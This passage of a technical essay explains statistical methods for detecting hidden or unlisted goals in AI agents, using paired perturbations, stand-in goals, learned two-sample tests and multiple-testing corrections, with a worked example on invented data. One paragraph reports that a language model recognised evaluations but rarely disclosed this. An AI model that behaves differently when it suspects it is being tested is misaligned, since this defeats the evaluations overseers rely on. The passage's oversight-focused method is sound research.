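Even a clear response to an irrelevant object may not come from a goal. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress, because collecting keys is common in games. Their instructions could also have contributed, since they explain in detail how keys and doors work, even for grids without a door, and include a line on whether the agent is carrying a key. It is also possible that any unusual symbol in the grid would have drawn the same response.

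An observer can distinguish between these explanations by making the change in several forms. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a grid with two equally short paths.

| Version | The agent wants keys | Any unusual object attracts it | The instructions prompt it to fetch keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key moved to the other path | Follows the key | Follows the key | Follows the key |
| Key replaced with a meaningless symbol | Even split | Goes to the symbol | Even split |
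| Explanation of keys deleted | Goes to the key | Goes to the key | Even split |
| Key on one path, meaningless symbol on the other | Goes to the key | Even split | Goes to the key |

Testing only one version of a change can be badly misleading. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to find a yellow line, varying only the random seed, and then offered them a red line and a yellow gem. Most agents strongly preferred the gem, as if they cared about color and not shape. But when the line was green, many preferred the line. The agents received images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and the green. The researchers conclude that an agent's preference depended mostly on which channel it had happened to use to detect its target. Because this varied with the random seed, a result from one agent may not hold for another trained in the same way.

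Adding forms also helps more than adding runs. Suppose the effect of a key on the agent's choice of path varies between forms with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, because of details such as the symbol or the wording. With one form and 1,000 runs of each version, the standard error for the effect of keys in general is about 10 points, and more runs would barely reduce it. Ten forms with 100 runs of each version per form require the same total number of runs but reduce the standard error to about 4 points.

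A language model that suspects it is being tested may respond to that, so both versions of a pair should look equally like a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

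If the agent behaves consistently across forms, an accident of wording is unlikely, but keys could still be consistently distracting it. The observer can test this by changing the number of steps needed to reach the key. An agent that wants the key should respond to that number, while a distracted agent should respond more to how close or conspicuous the key is. If a new wall adds ten steps to the path but leaves the key in plain view, an agent that wants the key should give up on it more often, but a distracted agent may still turn toward it and run into the wall.

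## Assembling the statistics into one test

An observer can easily derive 50 statistics from ties, errors, pauses, detours, surpluses and paired perturbations. Checking all of them would cause too many false alarms, while checking only one would miss most goals. According to *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), there is no general way to choose which checks to run on a model. With a goal model, however, the observer can simulate agents with known goals and find out which statistics detect those goals.

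1. List possible statistics of single actions, whole runs, resources and paired perturbations.
2. Simulate records from the fitted model and discard the statistics that the fit absorbs.
3. Estimate the power of the others against a varied collection of stand-in goals.
4. Choose a small set of statistics that detect different stand-ins.
5. Write down each statistic, the direction that counts as suspicious, and the threshold.
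6. Collect fresh runs, compute every statistic on them once, and report all the results.

The second step is needed even with fresh runs, because holdout checks can fail to detect a misfit when the fitted model matches the statistic's average, as Li and Huggins found.

### Estimating power with stand-in goals

A stand-in goal is a known goal that the observer leaves out of the candidate set to estimate a statistic's power. The easiest ones to use are the goals already in the set.

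1. Take one listed goal and simulate a few hundred records of an agent that pursues it.
2. Remove that goal from the candidate set and refit the remaining goals to each simulated record.
3. Work out the ties and the required resources again, because both depend on which goals are on the list.
4. Compute every statistic and count how often each one raises an alarm.

The share of alarms estimates the statistic's power against that goal. With 200 records, the standard error of this estimate is at most 3.5 percentage points. The observer then puts the goal back and repeats the steps with the next one.

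Listed goals are not enough as stand-ins for the missing one, as the room with the useless key shows. The three candidates there are squares on the center line. If the observer removes one and simulates an agent that wants it, a statistic based on where the agent stops will easily detect the missing goal. The route count will not, because an agent heading for any square on the center line goes left half the time. An observer who used only these stand-ins would therefore discard the route count, the one statistic that could reveal the attraction to the key.

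Removing a listed goal from the candidate set simulates an agent whose only goal is missing, but agents often pursue an unlisted goal alongside a listed one. The observer should therefore also simulate agents that pursue both a listed goal and a stand-in for an unlisted one, and look for stand-ins unlike the listed goals.

A language model can suggest more goals, given a description of the environment and the current list. A grammar of goals, which is a set of rules for combining parts into complete goals, can generate others. With four verbs (reach, avoid, collect, stay near) and ten objects, a grammar gives 40 simple goals. Joining two different simple goals with "before" gives another 1,560, such as "collect the coin before reaching the lamp". A language model tends to suggest goals that sound sensible, while a grammar also produces odd ones that nobody would think to write down.

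*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which an observer guesses which English word a player is spelling with lettered blocks. Depending on the blocks, there were between 145 and 807 possible words. The paper's program generates candidate goals by using letter statistics to complete partly built words, then discards those that would make the player's moves irrational. For example, if the player has stacked "ink", "pink" is a natural guess, but it becomes unlikely once the player puts a T on top of the P.

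The program's guesses overlapped with those of human participants by 0.33 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for an exact calculation over all the words. The program came closest to people when it kept only two guesses at a time. An observer could use the same approach to generate stand-ins that fit the old runs, but this program could never propose some goals, such as sorting the blocks by color.

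The strength of a stand-in also matters, because almost every statistic looks powerful against a very strong goal. Anau Montel, Alvey and Weniger (2024) address this problem in physics in *Tests for model misspecification in simulation-based inference*. They add many kinds of artificial distortion to simulated data and train neural networks to detect each kind. In their main example, they limit the size of a distortion to five times the noise in its estimate, so that it is detectable but not obvious. An observer can likewise scale every stand-in so that the best possible test of it would give a deviation of 3 standard errors. Differences in power then show how well each statistic tracks the goal.

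### Goals that nobody imagined

High power against stand-ins does not guarantee high power against a goal nobody imagined. Anau Montel and colleagues acknowledge that the power of their tests depends on which distortions they choose. If each of an observer's 60 stand-ins is a liking for some object, the chosen statistics may have high power against all 60 but none against a fear of the dark.

Using varied stand-ins reduces this risk. Suppose the chosen statistics detect stand-ins from 20 unrelated families. If those families were a random sample of the goals that agents really have, the observer could be 95% confident that the test misses no more than 14% of families. Sixty variations on a single family would count as one observation, so the limit would rise to 95%. The 14% figure is optimistic because real stand-ins are not a random sample. Still, adding a new family is more useful than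 adding new members of an old one.

The observer can also measure how well power carries over to new kinds of goals. They set aside a whole family, such as all the goals of avoiding something, choose statistics using the other families, and then estimate power against the family they set aside. If power averages 75% against the families used to choose the statistics and 30% against the families set aside, the 30% is the better guide to power against a goal the observer hasn't imagined.

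There is some evidence that strange alternatives need not be hard to find. In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) describe Auto-Psych, a system of language model agents that proposes, tests and revises models of human choices. To validate it, they left out one known model at a time, generated data from that model, and checked whether the system could rediscover it. The system consistently came closer to the missing model than the best of the remaining ones did.

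They then tried four "alien" models of how people judge whether coin flips look random, including one in which a sequence seems more random the more heads it has. The system recovered these even more accurately, perhaps because they were simpler. This experiment is the closest published parallel to stand-in goals covered here, but it measures how well a whole system recovers a model, not how often a particular statistic raises an alarm. The researchers also had to invent the alien models themselves.

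### Choosing a small set

The statistics with the highest individual power may not make the best set. Suppose there are ten stand-ins. Statistic A has 80% power against the first six, B has 75% against the same six, and C has 70% against the next three. Each statistic's power against the rest is just its 5% false alarm rate. A and B have the highest average power individually, but if the statistics are independent, A and B together average 61%, compared with 71% for A and C.

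The observer can build a set by starting with the best single statistic and repeatedly adding whichever one raises the average power most. Each addition makes the thresholds for the others stricter, so eventually adding another statistic lowers the average power. A separate direction is usually worth testing even if the goal behind it is less likely, as in the earlier example with three possible goals.

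### Statistics written by a language model

*CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) automated the first step of the procedure. Its system gives GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, a description of a data set and the code of a statistical model, but not the data itself. GPT-4 Turbo writes test statistics as short Python functions, and the system computes each one on the real data and on data simulated from the fitted model. A Bonferroni correction then adjusts the p-values for the number of statistics.

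To measure power and false alarms, Li and colleagues created six model-data pairs and generated 20 data sets for each. In some pairs the model was correct, and in others it was wrong in a known way, such as a Gaussian model for data with heavier tails. CriticAL proposed 24 statistics per model and raised an alarm if any corrected p-value was below the threshold. At every false alarm rate, it detected more of the wrong models than a check of the mean and variance. Its false alarm rate stayed close to the chosen level.

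The mean and variance are a weak comparison, because a Gaussian model has a parameter for each and can fit both. For the heavy-tailed data, CriticAL proposed kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, which the Gaussian model cannot adjust. The false alarm result is also imprecise, because if half of the 120 data sets had a correct model, we would expect only about three false alarms at the 5% level.

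Another experiment with CriticAL comes closer to the case of a missing goal. The simulated radon levels in houses depended on uranium and on the floor where the measurement was taken, but the model being criticized included only uranium. The data also had two irrelevant columns, county and soil. Of CriticAL's 20 criticisms, five passed the significance test, and four of these correctly pointed to the floor. Without such tests, a language model's criticisms often led to revisions that added every available column. However, the data already included the floor, whereas an observer may not have recorded the thing an agent wants.

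Li and colleagues evaluated CriticAL only on ordinary Bayesian statistical models. In principle it also works for goal models, since it needs only a model that the user can write as code and simulate. It often proposes statistics that compare subsets of the data. For an agent, one such statistic could be the error rate near keys minus the error rate elsewhere.

An observer who copies CriticAL's method should count the real record as one of the simulations, so that the p-value can't be zero. CriticAL's p-value is the share of simulated values at least as large as the real one. With 100 simulations, that share is zero by chance about 1% of the time for each statistic, and a p-value of zero stays significant under any correction for multiple tests. With the real record counted, the observer needs at least 479 simulations to reach the corrected threshold of 0.0021 for 24 statistics.

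Auto-Psych adapts CriticAL's method to human choices. In each round, one agent writes eight statistics for the current best model, and the system passes on those with an uncorrected p-value of at most 0.05. If the eight statistics were independent, a correct model would fail at least one of them 34% of the time at that threshold. The system also reports corrected p-values, but even these are not reliable false alarm rates, because the agent reads a sample of the responses before writing its statistics and the system then tests them on the same data.

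These shortcuts may be acceptable for Auto-Psych's purpose. *Joint p-Values for Higher-Powered Bayesian Model Checking with Frequentist Guarantees* (Cademartori, 2023) distinguishes checks used to improve a model from checks used to decide whether to reject it. Auto-Psych uses its checks to suggest new models, so a false alarm only wastes a proposal. The researchers then tested the best models from one domain on new data from 1,108 people. Two of the three predicted the responses significantly better than the best starting model, but the third did not.

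Reference games are also the closest these systems come to goal inference. In these games, a listener hears one word and guesses which object the speaker means, and many of the models assume that the speaker chose the word to help the listener. Neither system has a candidate set of goals to test. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) uses predictive checks to find and repair errors in statistical programs written by language models.

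### Learned statistics

Instead of choosing a statistic, an observer can have a program learn one. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) studies the classifier two-sample test, which trains a classifier to tell real runs from simulated ones and measures its accuracy on runs it has not seen. If the goal model is right, the accuracy should be about 50%.

Kernel tests use a function k, the kernel, that scores how similar two runs are. The most common one estimates the maximum mean discrepancy,

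MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are real runs and y and y′ are simulated ones. If real runs resemble each other more than they resemble simulated runs, the result tends to be large. The two methods are closely related. For a kernel built from a classifier's decisions, *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) proves that the MMD equals the difference between the classifier's accuracy and 1/2.

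The drawback of learning a statistic is that it uses up data. If an agent passes the useless key in 75% of 40 runs, the count of passes is 3.2 standard errors above its expected value. A classifier might need 20 of those runs for training. Even if it learns the right rule, which is to label runs that pass the key as real, its accuracy is only 62.5%. On 20 real and 20 simulated test runs, that is 1.6 standard errors above chance. Using thousands of simulated test runs, which take little compute, raises this to 2.2 standard errors.

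The classifier may also learn the wrong rule. Suppose each run has 50 unrelated yes-or-no features. Each feature is true in half of the simulated runs, and only one reflects the unlisted goal. A program that picks the feature with the largest difference in 20 training runs will be right only about 40% of the time. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) describes the same problem with learned kernels, which overfit when there are too few training samples.

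A kernel fixed in advance needs no training runs, but the test loses power as the number of features grows. In the simulations in *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023), power fell much more slowly when several kernels were combined. Some kernel tests are faster to compute, such as the one in *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025), which has slightly less power than the standard test. An observer with a few hundred runs has little reason to give up power for speed, because the standard test is already quick at that size.

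Particle physicists face a similar problem when they search for particles that no theory has predicted. In a bump hunt, they scan a range of possible masses for a local excess of events. The more places they look, the more likely they are to find an excess by chance, which physicists call the look-elsewhere effect. The scan needs no training on real data and shows where the excess is, but it can find only the shapes physicists scan for.

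| Method | Power | Data needs | What an alarm reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count chosen in advance | High if the count matches the goal | Lowest, since every run goes into the test | A specific behavior |
| Scan for many known patterns | High if one pattern matches | Somewhat higher, because of the correction | Which pattern fits best |
| Classifier or learned kernel | Can detect unforeseen differences | High, since it needs training runs | Little without further analysis |
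| Fixed kernel | Moderate, and falls with more features | No training runs | Only that the records differ |

The flexibility of learned statistics is a particular problem for goal inference. A classifier can pick up any flaw in the simulation, such as agents that make too many U-turns, and with enough data it will almost always find one. *AutoML Two-Sample Test* (2022) learns a function that scores each run, so an observer could read the highest-scoring runs to see what they have in common. A sensible compromise is to train such a function on the old runs, turn any interesting pattern into a simple count, and test the count on fresh runs.

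### Thresholds for several statistics

The Bonferroni correction splits a 5% false alarm rate equally among five statistics, so each gets 1%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and sometimes raises more alarms. It compares the smallest of the five p-values with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Auto-Psych uses for its corrected values, limits the expected share of alarms that are false. This suits an observer who wants several leads to investigate.

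The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when the statistics are strongly correlated. For example, two statistics that always agree amount to one test and need no correction. Anau Montel and colleagues account for correlations by simulation. They compute all the p-values for each simulated data set and keep the smallest. The global p-value is the share of simulated data sets whose smallest p-value is at least as small as the smallest from the real data. Their main example combines 303 tests this way. When testing a goal model, the observer should refit it to each simulated record, which also corrects for partial absorption.

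Cademartori proposes a joint p-value, the probability that a simulated record exceeds the real one on every statistic at once. It can combine several weak deviations, but it needs its own threshold. If five independent statistics each have a p-value of 0.2, the joint p-value is 0.0003, yet a correct model would produce a joint value that small about 10% of the time. Cademartori derives a limit on how often this can happen, and the observer can use this limit to set the threshold.

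### How many runs the test needs

Suppose the model predicts that the agent will take an option with probability p₀, and the observer wants to detect a real probability of p₁. The number of independent choices needed is about

n = [(z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_power √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²,

where z_α is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level and z_power is 0.842 for 80% power. The table gives the results for a tie, where p₀ = 1/2, when one or more statistics share a 5% false alarm rate equally.

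| Agent's real preference | 1 statistic | 5 statistics | 20 statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 to 25 | 23 | 38 | 51 |
| 60 to 40 | 153 | 249 | 330 |
| 55 to 45 | 617 | 1,001 | 1,329 |

Going from one statistic to 20 roughly doubles the number of choices needed to detect a preference, while halving the strength of the preference quadruples it. An observer can therefore reasonably test several directions but will struggle to detect a faint preference in any of them.

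Choices within a run do not count as independent, because the same plan, habit or room layout can influence all of them. A language model also sees its earlier moves and may repeat them. If a run contains m choices and any two have a correlation of r, the observer has to multiply the required number of choices by

1 + (m − 1)r.

With ten choices per run and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 2.8. Detecting a 60 to 40 preference then takes about 43 runs instead of 16. If the agent makes the same choice throughout each run, it takes 153 runs.

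Ignoring the correlation also causes false alarms. With the same factor of 2.8, a test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of about 16%. The simplest remedy, as with time spent near an object, is to compute one number per run.

### A worked case with five statistics

The data and p-values in this example are invented. An agent delivers parcels in a simulated office, and the candidate set contains four desks as possible destinations. After testing many statistics against stand-ins, the observer chooses five and gives each a one-sided threshold of 1%. The fresh data are 100 ordinary deliveries and 60 pairs of runs, with a toolbox on the left in one run of each pair and on the right in the other. No candidate goal requires tools, and each statistic uses at most one choice per run.

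| Statistic | Invented result | Expected under the model | Invented p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie count: takes the corridor with more open doors | 54 of 100 | 50 | 0.24 |
| Error direction: wrong turn leads toward a tool, not away from it | 21 of 30 | 15 | 0.021 |
| Detours: passes a tool, compared with equally long plain detours | 14 of 24 | 12 | 0.27 |
| Surplus acquisition: picks up a spare tool at no cost | 24 of 50 | 25 | 0.66 |
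| Paired perturbation: changes sides to follow the toolbox | 24 of 32 | 16 | 0.0035 |

In 28 of the 60 pairs the agent took the same side both times, so only the other 32 show whether it follows the toolbox. The p-value for the paired perturbation is below its 1% threshold and is 0.0175 after correction, so the test as a whole raises an alarm. The error direction would be significant on its own at the 5% level, but not after correction. Its p-value is also above the 1.25% threshold that Holm's method sets for it.

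The agent seems drawn toward tools but doesn't seem to want to have them, since it leaves a free tool behind about half the time. It might like being near tools, or the toolbox might distract it. To find out which, the observer could replace the toolbox with an equally conspicuous object, or put the toolbox behind glass, where the agent can see it but not reach it.

The error direction is also worth testing again on new runs. If 70% of errors really lead toward tools, 37 errors are enough for 80% power at the 5% level. But the observer chose to retest this statistic because its result was high, so 70% is probably an overestimate. Planning for 60% would require 153 errors, or about 510 deliveries.

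### Common mistakes

An observer who chooses statistics after seeing the data can no longer trust the thresholds. In the office, someone who looked at the fresh runs first might have tested only the direction of errors and reported a significant p-value of 0.021. Correcting for all five statistics raises it to 0.105. An observer who notices something unexpected in the fresh runs should test it on the next set.

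*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a system with a similar rule. Before an agent makes a change, a language model lists ways in which the change could fail. The model gathers evidence only after making this list, and it has to mark each possible failure as confirmed, dismissed or unresolved. The two stages are separate because a model that lists and checks possible failures together tends to list those that look easy to resolve. An observer who hopes that the candidate set is complete could make the same mistake.

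Reporting only the statistic that raised an alarm hides how many others the observer tried and discards useful evidence. In the office, the paired perturbation alone would suggest that the agent wants tools, and only the unremarkable surplus count is evidence against this.

The absence of an alarm also does not prove that the list is complete. According to *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), how much a passed check supports a model depends on how likely a false model was to pass it. Suppose the observer initially thinks there is a 30% chance of an unlisted goal, and the test has a 5% false alarm rate. If the test has 80% power against the goals the agent might have, the absence of an alarm lowers that chance to 8%. If the power is 20%, the chance falls only to 27%. Cherep and colleagues make a similar point about research on animals, where failing to detect an ability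 does not show that the animal lacks it.

One way to avoid reading too much into a test that detects no misfit is to allow an "undecided" verdict. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) compares fitted models with real behavior on three statistics, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A model reproduces a statistic if more than 97.5% of its simulated values are within 0.05 of the observed one. It fails if fewer than 2.5% are, and anything in between is undecided.

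By this rule, the tie count in the office is undecided. The agent chose the corridor with more open doors 54% of the time, and only about 59% of simulated values would fall within five percentage points of that. Even if the agent had split its choices exactly evenly, the observer would need about 500 ties to conclude that the model reproduces the statistic.
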